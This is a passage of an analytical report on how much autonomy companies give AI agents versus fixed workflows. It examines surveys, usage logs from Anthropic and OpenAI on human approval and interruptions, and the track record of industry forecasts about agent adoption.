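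Hybrids are therefore likely to last, though their mix of fixed steps and agent decisions may change. In open-ended work such as sales, the model may take over the planning while code still controls permissions and approvals, as Salesforce intends with Hunter. In routine work, coding agents may turn more of the steps into fixed code. A refund agent whose only remaining fixed step is approval for refunds above $50 is still a hybrid, so counting hybrids wouldn't show how much freedom companies had given them.

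## What companies say they have deployed

Many companies tell researchers that people set the order of their AI agents' tasks, check the results, or both. Surveys differ far more on how many companies have agents at all. Published figures for agents in production range from 5% to 76%, largely because the surveys count different things. Few include a question about how much a model decides during a run.

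### What builders reported in 2025

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) questioned the engineers who build agents rather than the executives who buy them. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with a system in full production and six with one in a pilot. Their online survey drew 306 responses, and they based their main results on the 86 that concerned systems in production or a pilot.

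Sixteen of the 20 teams had built what Pan and colleagues call structured workflows, in which people define the sequence of tasks in advance. One insurance system always looks up a patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, but a model decides how to complete each task. The study doesn't separate hybrids like this one from fully fixed workflows, so the 16 teams all fixed the order of tasks but didn't necessarily fix every step within them.

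Only one team let its agent explore without constraints. That agent updates code for newer versions of Spark, a data-processing program, in an isolated environment where automatic tests check the result. GitHub's coding agent has similar limits.

In the survey, 68% of deployed systems ran at most ten steps before needing user input, and 47% ran fewer than five. Only 60 people answered this question, so even a random sample would have had a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Pan and colleagues interpret the low numbers as deliberate restraint, but they asked how many steps could run "until user input is required", and the user could be a customer or even another program. A support chatbot that looks up an order, checks the delivery date and replies has run fewer than five steps when it stops to wait for the customer's next message, even if nobody at the company reviews its work.

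The number of steps also doesn't show who chose them, so the 68% is better evidence that runs were short than that their steps were fixed. Longer runs made up a larger share when Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research systems. Companies may tighten limits on run length before they deploy a system, or the experimental systems may do longer tasks.

The interviews are better evidence of what teams intended. Teams said they fixed the order of tasks to keep their systems controllable and to let experts check the work. Six teams let their agents read data but not change it. One such agent diagnosed faults in running software and proposed repairs, which engineers carried out. Systems that dealt with outsiders had especially tight limits, including mandatory approval at critical steps.

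Of the 29 survey respondents who ranked their challenges, 38% put technical performance first, which includes reliability, compared with 17% for compliance and user trust and 3% for governance. This suggests that many of the limits these builders set could loosen as models improve. However, most respondents were technical staff, and their companies' lawyers might have ranked compliance higher. Pan and colleagues suggest that human oversight could last as a design principle, but data from a single year can't show whether it will.

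The survey and interviews weaken one premise of the argument that competition favors agents, which is that human review will become an intolerable delay. Two thirds of the surveyed systems were allowed to take minutes or longer to respond, and only five of the 20 interviewed teams needed answers in real time. Teams said that an agent taking five minutes was still more than ten times faster than giving the job to a colleague. For such work, a company loses little by waiting for a reviewer, though it still has to pay for the reviewer's time.

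Among respondents who had compared their agent with a non-agentic alternative, 83% preferred the agent. This figure seems to come from about 12 people, since 31 answered the question about comparisons and 39% of them had made one. Each had helped build the system they described, and it had reached at least a pilot, so the survey would have missed most agents that lost such a comparison. The 83% doesn't measure how often agents beat scripts, partly because the alternatives included manual work as well as other software.

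Pan and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks, a summit and an online course on agents at Berkeley, and a meetup for people with agents in production. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Survey respondents decided for themselves what counted as an agent, and could include systems they thought of as assistants. People who attend events about agents are probably more enthusiastic about them than people at the average company, so their restraint is stronger evidence than the same answers from skeptics would be.

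The study's main weakness is now its age. Teams named Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3 among their models, and METR has since measured far longer time horizons. *Measuring Agents in Production* appeared again at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, but with the same percentages. A team that stopped its agent after ten steps in 2025 may have removed that limit by now.

Better models don't reach existing systems automatically, though. Some teams told Pan and colleagues that a new model could break an agent whose instructions and tests suited the old one, and one team kept older models running for this reason. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports similar trouble from an October 2026 survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a production system within the past year. Of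 those, 70% had needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering and 36% had needed more than a month, while 13% had needed almost none. The question covered every kind of AI system, so the answers don't show whether agents are harder to upgrade than fixed workflows with model steps.

### Did companies become more cautious in 2026?

VentureBeat's surveys come closest to showing a change over time. In June, July and August 2026, it asked whether companies let AI agents put changes into production without human review if the changes passed automated tests. The question covered changes to code and systems, not everyday decisions such as refunds.

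*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) compares the July and August answers from companies that deploy autonomous agents.

| Companies that deploy autonomous agents | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow some unreviewed changes, or are building toward it | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future | 20% | 42% |

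June's result looks like part of the same decline, but only if companies without autonomous agents are counted. With them included, VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reported that two thirds of 157 companies allowed unreviewed changes or were building toward them, compared with 47% in August.

The 56% support in August included 32% who already allowed certain low-risk changes, or changes by certain low-risk agents, without review. The other 24% hoped to do so within a year. A company can drop a plan in a month more easily than it can rebuild a review process, so the fall may reflect a change in mood more than a change in practice.

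The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at companies with autonomous agents. Plumb notes that 53% of all respondents made the final decision on AI purchases, up from 44% in July. That change can't explain the decline in willingness to skip review. Decision-makers were more willing than average in July, at 88%, so having more of them should have raised the August total, but their own figure fell to 61%.

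Other differences between the two samples might explain the drop. Both consisted of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and VentureBeat didn't follow the same people from month to month. Suppose 90% of enthusiastic companies and 40% of cautious ones allow or plan unreviewed changes, and none changes its mind. The overall share would still fall from 75% in July to 56% in August if enthusiastic companies made up 70% of the July sample and 32% of the August sample.

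Another result suggests that the two surveys reached somewhat different sets of companies. The share of respondents using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August, and companies rarely adopt development tools that quickly. If companies had really turned toward human review, more respondents should also have named it as the reliability investment that would grow most, but about 30% did in both months.

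If companies did become more cautious, the reason is unknown, though bad experiences are a plausible cause. Of the August respondents whose companies test systems before release, 61% had seen an agent or other language-model feature pass the tests and then fail customers within the past year. The comparable figure was about half in June and 49% in July, according to a briefing by Renascence. But the August survey may have attracted more people with such a failure to report. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown wasn't the cause, because it came later, in September.

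The 61% is the share of companies that had at least one failure, so the failure rate per release could be much lower. If each release had a 2% chance of failing customers, a company with 47 releases a year would have a 61% chance of at least one failure. The figure also covers language-model features that aren't agents, including fixed workflows with a model step. It gives companies a reason not to rely on automated tests alone, whether they use fixed workflows or agents.

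### Why adoption figures disagree

Sinequa's survey shows the effect of definitions most clearly, because the same 740 executives answered every question. Depending on the definition, the share of companies with agents ranges from 10% to 76%. ChapsVision, the company behind Sinequa, ran the survey in March 2026 at businesses with at least 5,000 employees. One chart shows 76% of companies in production, but the text gives 51%. The chart's categories suggest that the lower figure counts companies that call their use of agents "scaling" or "mature", and that the higher one adds those in initial production. Under the survey's own definition, which requires a system that carries out tasks autonomously, the share was 24%. Only 10% of companies had several agents working together.

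HFS Research and Infosys, an IT services company, surveyed 505 large companies in 2026 for *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control*. HFS concludes that 60% of companies use even their most advanced agents for simple, rules-based tasks. That figure includes the 29% whose agent executes one task and the 31% whose agent "handles multi-step logic", such as processing an invoice and sending it for approval. But the answer options didn't mention rules, and an agent could choose its own steps when processing an invoice. Another 20% said their agent made decisions based on context. The clearest cases of autonomous agents are the 13% whose agent sets goals and replans and the 7% whose agent coordinates with people or other agents on its own.

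Both surveys asked about a company's most advanced system, so they measure how far companies have gone with agents, not how much work agents do. A company with one autonomous agent and fifty fixed workflows counts as having an autonomous agent. Among the companies that told Sinequa they were scaling or mature, 46% had autonomous agents as their most advanced deployment and 26% had AI that follows prescribed paths. The companies in the 46% could still run most of their work through prescribed paths.

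Dynatrace's *The pulse of Agentic AI in 2026* counts projects rather than companies. It reports that 50% of agentic AI projects are in production for limited uses or departments and 23% are in mature use across the company. Counting projects can give a much higher figure than counting companies. For example, if one company has nine live projects and nine other companies have one pilot each, half of the projects are live but only a tenth of the companies have a live project.

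At the other extreme, Ellison's *85% of Enterprises Are Testing AI Agents. Only 5% Are Running Them* cites data from Cisco, which sells networking equipment. *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026*, by the research firm Forrester, reports a similar gap. Three quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agentic AI, but only a small minority, which the report doesn't quantify, use it in meaningful production beyond "agentish" chatbots. The reasons it gives include uncertain returns and the cost of logging every autonomous action well enough to defend it to an auditor.

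| Survey | Who answered | Sponsor or publisher | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinequa, broad measure | 740 executives at large companies | Seller of AI agents | Agents in production at any scale | 76% of companies |
| Sinequa, strict measure | The same 740 executives | Seller of AI agents | Autonomous task execution in production | 24% of companies |
| Dynatrace | Companies with agent projects | Seller of monitoring software | Projects in limited or company-wide production | 73% of projects |
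| HFS Research | 505 decision-makers at large companies | Research firm and IT services company | Most advanced agent sets goals or coordinates on its own | 20% of companies |
| Forrester | Enterprise leaders | Research and advisory firm | Meaningful production beyond chatbots | "Small minority" |
| Cisco, cited by Ellison | Organizations | Seller of networking equipment | Agents moved into production | 5% of organizations |

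Sponsors can benefit from either high or low figures, because a high figure can make customers afraid of falling behind and a low one can persuade them that they need help. The HFS study with Infosys finds that companies should redesign their processes, which is work Infosys sells. Sinequa finds that agents need better access to company knowledge, and ChapsVision sells data and AI software. Dynatrace wants monitoring to become "a foundational control layer". These interests probably influence which definitions and results get the most attention, though they don't make the figures false.

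### Budgets, review and withdrawn agents

Budgets look more favorable to autonomous agents than deployments do. Sinequa asked companies what share of their AI budget goes to fully autonomous agents. The share was less than a quarter at 40% of companies, between a quarter and a half at 33%, and at least half at 27%. If every company counts equally, the average share is between 22% and 53%.

More companies said they devoted at least half of their AI budget to fully autonomous agents (27%) than said they had any in production (24%). Some of the money may pay for systems that haven't launched. Executives may also have been unsure what to count, since only 13% said they could easily tell a real agent from an assistant or chatbot. Yet when asked what would make more valuable uses possible, more of them named higher accuracy (47%) and higher predictability (37%) than autonomous execution (26%).

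Human review is common, but surveys use the term loosely. Sinequa states that 90% of companies keep human oversight. In its breakdown, 17% have a person involved at every step, 36% have people review outputs, 16% make spot checks and 19% watch monitoring dashboards. Watching a dashboard isn't strictly human review, so the true share is between 17% and 53%, depending on when people review the outputs.

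Later surveys also find companies combining autonomy with controls. In October, The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026) reported that 90% of respondents to a vendor's survey planned to pursue autonomous IT, but 77% required human approval. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* reports that 48% of 1,667 executives surveyed between April and June 2026 said agents act across workflows, and 75% said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by AI. In November, Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reported that more than half of 3,600 decision-makers had AI that could act on its own.

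University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that 74% of companies in a survey of 2,527 decision-makers had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent. Sinch, a communications platform, ran the survey. The most common trigger was exposure of customer data. In 16% of cases the company couldn't work out what had gone wrong, a problem an audit trail should solve.

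The 74% figure gives only limited support to the prediction that companies will try agents and return to scripts. A rollback may only restore an earlier version of the same agent, and the figure would include a company that shut down one agent and kept nine. The rate was higher, at 81%, among companies with the most mature governance. Those companies may run more agents or notice more faults, so a rollback can indicate working controls as well as a failed design.

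### What surveys can establish about direction

Adoption figures from different surveys can't be joined into a trend. *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026) reported in October that 62% of large companies were deploying agents. Sinequa's March survey put adoption at 24% by a strict measure and 76% by a broad one. Adoption therefore seems to have more than doubled in seven months or to have fallen, depending on which Sinequa figure is used.

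Companies' trust in agents is equally hard to track. Lichtenberg (2025) reported that 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own, based on a July 2025 survey of 603 leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services. The automation vendor Workato and Amazon Web Services sponsored the survey. The 2026 surveys covered approval, budgets or production use instead, so they can't show whether trust has grown.

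Only VentureBeat asked a similar enough question more than once to suggest a trend, and the responses shifted toward human approval over one summer. Even if the change was real, it favored human review rather than fixed workflows.

In the HFS study, 37% of companies were layering agents on top of existing workflows, 32% were adjusting existing processes to suit agents, and 21% were redesigning or creating workflows for them. Most companies were therefore adding agents to processes they already had. UiPath similarly says that its customers keep their robots and add agents for other work. But "workflow" in the HFS question can include tasks that people do by hand, so the answers don't show how many scripts stayed in use.

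Researchers would have to survey the same companies each year to learn which design is gaining. They would need to ask how many cases of a routine job, such as paying invoices, went through scripts, agents and people, what replaced any retired scripts, and whether people or agents wrote the new scripts. Executives may not know these details, and the autonomy they report can differ from what their staff allow in daily use, which only logs record.

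## What usage records show about the autonomy people grant

Anthropic and OpenAI both published analyses of their agent usage logs in 2026. The logs show that people let coding agents choose most of their own steps while staying ready to interrupt. They contain much less evidence about routine office work, such as handling refunds and invoices, where companies more often have to choose between a fixed workflow and an agent.

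The most detailed analysis is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on records from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. The API records cover thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably group separate requests into sessions. Claude did much of the classifying because privacy rules keep the researchers from reading the messages themselves.

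### How people supervise a coding agent

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between a user's message and the moment it stops. At these rates, the chance of at least one interruption in a four-turn session would be 31% for experienced users and 19% for the newer group.

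Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A newcomer who approves every command has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who distrusted the agent may have quit before their 750th session. The comparison covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February averaged about five a day, which is unusually heavy use.

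Claude also stops on its own to get clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches. So even with automatic approval, people still make some decisions.

The median turn stayed near 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. It then declined somewhat, which Anthropic suggests was partly because many new users arrived and people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks. Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn.

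### What a million tool calls can show

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API, which are requests by a model to use a tool, such as to edit a file or send a message. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

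Counting calls gives long coding jobs too much weight. Suppose a company's agents do 10 coding jobs with 100 calls each and 500 refund cases with two calls each. Coding makes up half the calls but only 2% of the jobs. The weighting also affects the safety figures. If people were involved in 90% of the software calls, the overall figure of 73% would mean they were involved in about 56% of the others.

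Irreversible actions are also a greater concern than their small share suggests, since they amount to about 8,000 calls in the sample. If these calls were spread evenly, a job with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain jobs instead, so that many coding jobs include none while most calls by an agent that emails customers are irreversible.

Claude classified each call from its context alone, which often didn't show whether the action was real. Some of the financial trades may have been simulations, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest actions were security tests. When researchers checked the classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes counted a person who wasn't steering the agent as involved. The 73% is therefore an upper bound on the share of calls with human involvement,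 and at least about a quarter ran with none visible. Someone may still have checked the results later in the customer's software, which Anthropic can't see.

Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical as tasks take more steps, so a company can't assume that people supervise the hardest work most closely.

The study counts any AI system with tools as an agent, so it would include a refund workflow in which the model only looks up an order and code makes every other choice.

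### Who makes the decisions

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study by Anthropic, comes closer to measuring what chooses the next step. It used a classifier to analyze about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, separated planning (what to do) from execution (how to do it), and credited each decision to the user or to Claude.

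On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but 20% of the execution decisions. Each user message led to about ten actions, or about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

By these figures, Claude Code in a typical session is an autonomous agent that works toward a goal a person has set, often using an approach a person has chosen. However, the shares count all decisions equally, so choosing a database could count the same as choosing which file to change first. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. That use would include most of companies' unattended systems, both fixed workflows and agents.

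### Why "automated" use doesn't show autonomy

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for, covers more kinds of work. It calls an exchange "automated" if the user hands over a task with little further input, and "augmented" if the user learns from Claude, checks work with it or refines a result over several rounds.

Anthropic (2026) reported that 45% of conversations in Claude's consumer app were automated and 52% were augmented in November 2025. Automated use dominated on the API, whose traffic Anthropic attributes mostly to businesses. Office and administrative tasks rose from about 10% of API records in August to 13% in November, which suggests that businesses were handing over more email, document processing and scheduling. The following edition (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the shares of sales outreach and automated trading had at least doubled by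 February.

These figures show that businesses give Claude whole tasks, but not whether Claude chooses the steps. If Claude only labels the emails in a fixed refund workflow, its work counts as automated because no person takes part in the exchange. A refund agent that investigated the complaint by itself would also count as automated. But a coding agent that chooses most of its own actions may count as augmented because its user keeps refining the result.

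In the February data, the automated share of API traffic fell sharply after Claude Code, an autonomous agent, had grown into a large part of that traffic. This odd result could happen if many coding sessions count as augmented, because wider use of the agent would then lower measured automation.

A later edition, with data from spring 2026, rates autonomy directly on a scale from 1 to 5. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, Anthropic found more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, its agent for office tasks. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code. The difference in autonomy shrank but persisted when the same class of model did the work, so a model's autonomy seems to depend partly on the product it runs in.

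A company could tell whether its own system is a fixed workflow or an autonomous agent by reading the code. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, from the research organization GovAI, proposes scoring the software that runs a model instead of observing what the model does. That would distinguish the refund workflow from the refund agent even if their logs looked alike. But outside researchers would need access to the code, which companies have little reason to share.

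### Can models handle more freedom than people give them?

Anthropic concludes from its February study that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping when new models came out, which suggests people were giving the models freedom they could already have handled. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

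Anthropic also compares the longest turns in its usage records, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. It warns that the two aren't directly comparable, because a time horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent runs.

The comparison also assumes a 50% success rate. At 99%, Ord's original formula cuts the five-hour horizon to a little over four minutes, so someone who needs a dependable result may be right to keep tasks short or watch closely. The figures from Anthropic's staff don't isolate unused ability either, because Anthropic released a better model during those months, and a better model needs less help. Anthropic also earns more when customers delegate more.

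The overhang is more plausible for approval of individual actions. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking users on its individual and team plans to approve Claude Code's actions by default, and a classifier now decides which ones to block. One reason Anthropic gives in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* is that users had been approving 97% of the requests.

Most of those requests were probably harmless, but people also missed dangerous ones. In Anthropic's tests, as reported by the developer site Hyrax, people caught a dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%, while the classifier caught 89%. People caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the clerks in the invented invoice example caught only 13.6% of errors, the agent would have to get more than about 5.9% of invoices wrong, rather than 0.9%, for their review to be worth its cost.

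However, Hyrax reports that users rejected 39% of Claude's plans. That fits the June study, in which people focused on what the agent would do and left most of the details to it.

Anthropic says that business customers who adopted automatic mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Those customers chose the mode, so they may have been more productive anyway, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their quality. The new default also makes later usage records harder to interpret, because more automatic approval after August may only mean that people left the settings alone. Companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan still have to turn automatic mode on.

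### What OpenAI's records add

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares three groups of people who use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work: those with personal accounts, those with accounts through an organization, and OpenAI's own staff. The figures are for June 2026.

| | Personal accounts | Organizational accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
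| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of text output from Codex and ChatGPT, in tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a saved skill that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

A minority of heavy users accounts for most of the output. In organizations, the average engineer produced 26.8% of their tokens with Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of all tokens engineers used. Agent use therefore looks much more widespread when measured by total tokens than by how much each person uses agents.

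People also asked for bigger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of people with personal accounts made at least one request that month that a model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. These figures count requests whether or not Codex completed them.

The growth in skills matters most for the choice between fixed workflows and autonomous agents. A skill is a reusable set of instructions for an agent, sometimes with scripts attached. The share of weekly Codex users who used one rose from 5.4% on March 1 to 26.6% on June 11. Some skills come with the product, such as one for generating images, but others record a team's own procedure for a task like a monthly report. The model still interprets the instructions, so a skill isn't a fixed workflow, but any script inside it runs the same way each time. People who use agents heavily are therefore writing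 down some of the steps again, as they would for a fixed workflow.

There is less data from the second half of 2026, and most of it comes from OpenAI's research staff. In September, OpenAI reported that agents there were running for a combined 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this doesn't mean research output rose 3.1-fold, because several agents can run at once and some of their work may be of little use.

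The same report contains evidence against a large overhang on long tasks. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI's researchers know the models well and are strongly encouraged to delegate, so they are unlikely to have intervened out of timidity. But some interventions may have been optional. Anthropic found that 32% of interruptions to Claude Code supplied missing context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow or doing too much, and 5% happened because the user had changed the requirements.

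Programmers may give agents more freedom if they can set tighter limits. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an October study of software practitioners, 56.1% of survey respondents wanted finer control over what an agent can access or do, and 57.9% wanted lasting records such as audit logs. One respondent wanted to confine agents to chosen folders and tools to avoid having to pay constant attention.

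### Why coding moved first

A programmer can run an agent's code and see within minutes whether it works, read the change before it affects customers, and restore the last good version if something breaks. Anthropic gives similar reasons for expecting slower adoption in law, medicine and finance, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it. Johnston and colleagues add that software work is already digital and divides into many small tasks.

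Another possible explanation is that programmers built these agents and tried them first on their own work. Anthropic's June study offers a partial test, because it includes people from other occupations who used Claude Code to write programs. Their coding sessions succeeded 29% of the time by Anthropic's stricter measure, compared with 34% for people in software jobs. By a looser measure that includes partial success, the rates were 88% and 89%. So agents work well on code even when the user doesn't work in software.

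Users still have to understand the problem. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, sessions met the stricter standard for success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users at intermediate level and above. That standard requires firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Such evidence is easier to get for code than for a memo, so the measure would favor coding even if Claude were equally good at both.

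Other occupations can adopt agents quickly when their employer promotes them. At OpenAI, legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex in January 2026. By early April it produced about 20% of their tokens, and within another month about 75%. OpenAI was running training sessions at the time and didn't limit usage. But some of this use may not have been legal or recruiting work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that engineering or coding made up more than a quarter of what staff in business functions did with Codex.

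### Which other work resembles coding

The entries below are rough judgments about typical cases, not measurements.

| Work | When a mistake shows | Whether the company can undo it | Whether the user can judge the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Often at once, if totals must match | Yes, until someone acts on it | Usually |
| Diagnosing computer faults | Within minutes or hours | Often, by restoring the old settings | Yes |
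| Matching invoices to orders | At once, if the records disagree | Yes, until payment | Yes |
| Sales emails | Slowly, through missing replies | No | Yes, by reading them |
| Drafting contracts | Sometimes years later | Until someone signs | Only with legal knowledge |
| Choosing medical treatment | After days or years | Often not | Only with medical knowledge |

Data analysis and fault diagnosis come closest to coding, and people are increasingly using agents for data analysis. Between October 2025 and April 2026, data analysis and writing together rose from about 10% to 20% of Claude Code sessions. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) lists data analysis among the fastest-growing tasks for Codex users who aren't developers, a group that made up about 20% of users in June.

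The growth of sales outreach on Anthropic's API shows that work doesn't need every one of these traits. Nobody can unsend a bad sales email, but it usually does little harm. Mistakes in contracts and medical treatment can do more, so people in those fields have more reason to limit agents to research and drafts.

Matching invoices to orders has all three traits, but those traits help a script as much as an agent because the steps are almost always the same. Coding suited agents because a programmer can easily check the result but can't list the steps beforehand. The same is true of diagnosing an unfamiliar computer fault, where each test determines what to try next, and of handling the few invoices that don't match any order.

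## Earlier forecasts and how they have fared

Since early 2025, a research firm, company executives, an AI developer and a prominent skeptic have predicted how far agents would get by particular dates. Few of these forecasts have come due, and most are worded too vaguely to judge as right or wrong.

### What Gartner predicted

In June 2025, Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. It also expected that by 2028 agentic AI would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously, up from 0% in 2024, and that 33% of business software applications would include it, up from less than 1%.

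Gartner was therefore predicting both many failures and rapid growth. Its analyst Anushree Verma said that many uses described as agentic didn't need agents, and advised companies to use agents for decisions and ordinary automation for routine workflows. Because this advice divides work by type of task, it's a mistake to cite the 40% figure as a prediction that companies will go back to scripts.

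Gartner seems to have kept the cancellation forecast. Its Japanese branch was still using the figure in August 2026, according to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026).

The forecast for applications is less stable. Two months after the first announcement, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of business applications would include "task-specific AI agents" by the end of 2026. If those agents count as agentic AI, applications would pass the 33% mark well ahead of the original date. Either Gartner had become much more optimistic, or it was counting something different. The August announcement also gives the figure as "up to 40%" in one place, which sets no minimum.

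Small differences in wording also matter in forecasts about decisions. Eight days before the 15% forecast, Gartner (2025) predicted that AI agents would augment or automate half of business decisions. The two figures are compatible because a clerk who reads an agent's suggestion before paying an invoice has made an augmented decision but not an autonomous one.

### Canceled projects and growing use

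Suppose companies start 1,000 agent projects in mid-2025, 2,000 a year later and 4,000 a year after that, and cancel half of each batch after 12 months. By the end of 2027 they would have canceled 1,500 projects and would still be running 5,500, more than five times as many as at the start.

In this example, companies have canceled 50% of the projects that existed when Gartner made its forecast, but only 21% of all the projects started by the deadline. The forecast is therefore correct only if it covers just the projects that existed when it was made. Verma described most projects at the time as early experiments, which suggests that Gartner meant only those projects, but Gartner didn't specify this in the forecast.

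A cancellation also doesn't show what replaced the agent. The company may have written a script, bought a better agent or gone back to using clerks. A 40% cancellation rate for agents would fall within the 30 to 50% failure rate that EY reported for first RPA projects, so it wouldn't be evidence for either design.

Two newer forecasts have the same weakness. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Gartner* (2026) reports a prediction that by 2028, 70% of enterprises will abandon agentic systems built by vendors' visiting engineers, because costs will soar and the companies won't be able to develop the systems themselves once the contracts end. Some of those companies may build their own agents instead.

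In May 2026, Gartner (2026) also predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would "demote or decommission" autonomous agents because of governance gaps they found only after something went wrong. Gartner sorts agents into four levels. A Level 1 agent can only read data, and a Level 2 agent drafts actions for people to carry out. A Level 3 agent carries out each action after a person approves it, and a Level 4 agent acts within set limits while people check exceptions and logs. Demoting an agent from Level 4 to Level 3 means a person must approve each action, but the model can still choose the steps.

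### Executives, a developer and a skeptic

Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) reports that 61% of the leaders it surveyed expect most AI agents to be "generally autonomous" within four years, with people providing oversight. Deloitte surveyed 501 senior managers and executives in the United States between April and June. Every respondent worked on agents at a company that was at least piloting them, so the survey left out the companies most likely to doubt the technology.

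The 61% is the share of leaders who hold this view, not the share of work they expect agents to do. Most of a company's agents could be autonomous while scripts still handled nine tenths of its cases. Only 15% of the same leaders had scaled up agents that work together across departments, and 70% said they didn't feel able to trust and govern agents. Three quarters agreed that people working with agents create more value than agents working alone.

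In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies" (quoted in Marcus, 2025, *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*).

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, had predicted the opposite on January 1. He wrote in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that agents would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases", and that companies would adopt AI in production only tentatively. A year later, he judged in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* that 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions had come true, including the one about agents.

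By most accounts, Marcus's forecast for 2025 was more accurate than Altman's. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, concludes that other kinds of work got no equivalent of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In one example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu and failed. Newport's conclusion holds less well now, since by June 2026 about a fifth of Codex users weren't developers.

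Shopping agents also fell short of a 2025 forecast that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases completed by agents, and that spending on advertising through agents would reach $5 billion. Neither part came true, according to State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). Gartner (2025) expects agents to act as intermediaries in 90% of purchases between businesses by 2028, though "intermediary" could cover anything from comparing prices to signing the contract.

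### Scoring the forecasts

Most forecasters didn't say how to test their forecasts, so the table lists a suggested test that would clearly settle each one.

| Claim | Made | Due | What would count as true | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects (Gartner) | June 2025 | End of 2027 | Over 40% of the projects under way in June 2025 have ended | No published count |
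| Agentic AI makes 15% of daily work decisions (Gartner) | June 2025 | 2028 | 15% of decisions in a sample of workplaces, with an agreed unit | None |
| 33% of business applications include agentic AI (Gartner) | June 2025 | 2028 | In a third of a fixed list of products, a model can choose the next step | No published count |
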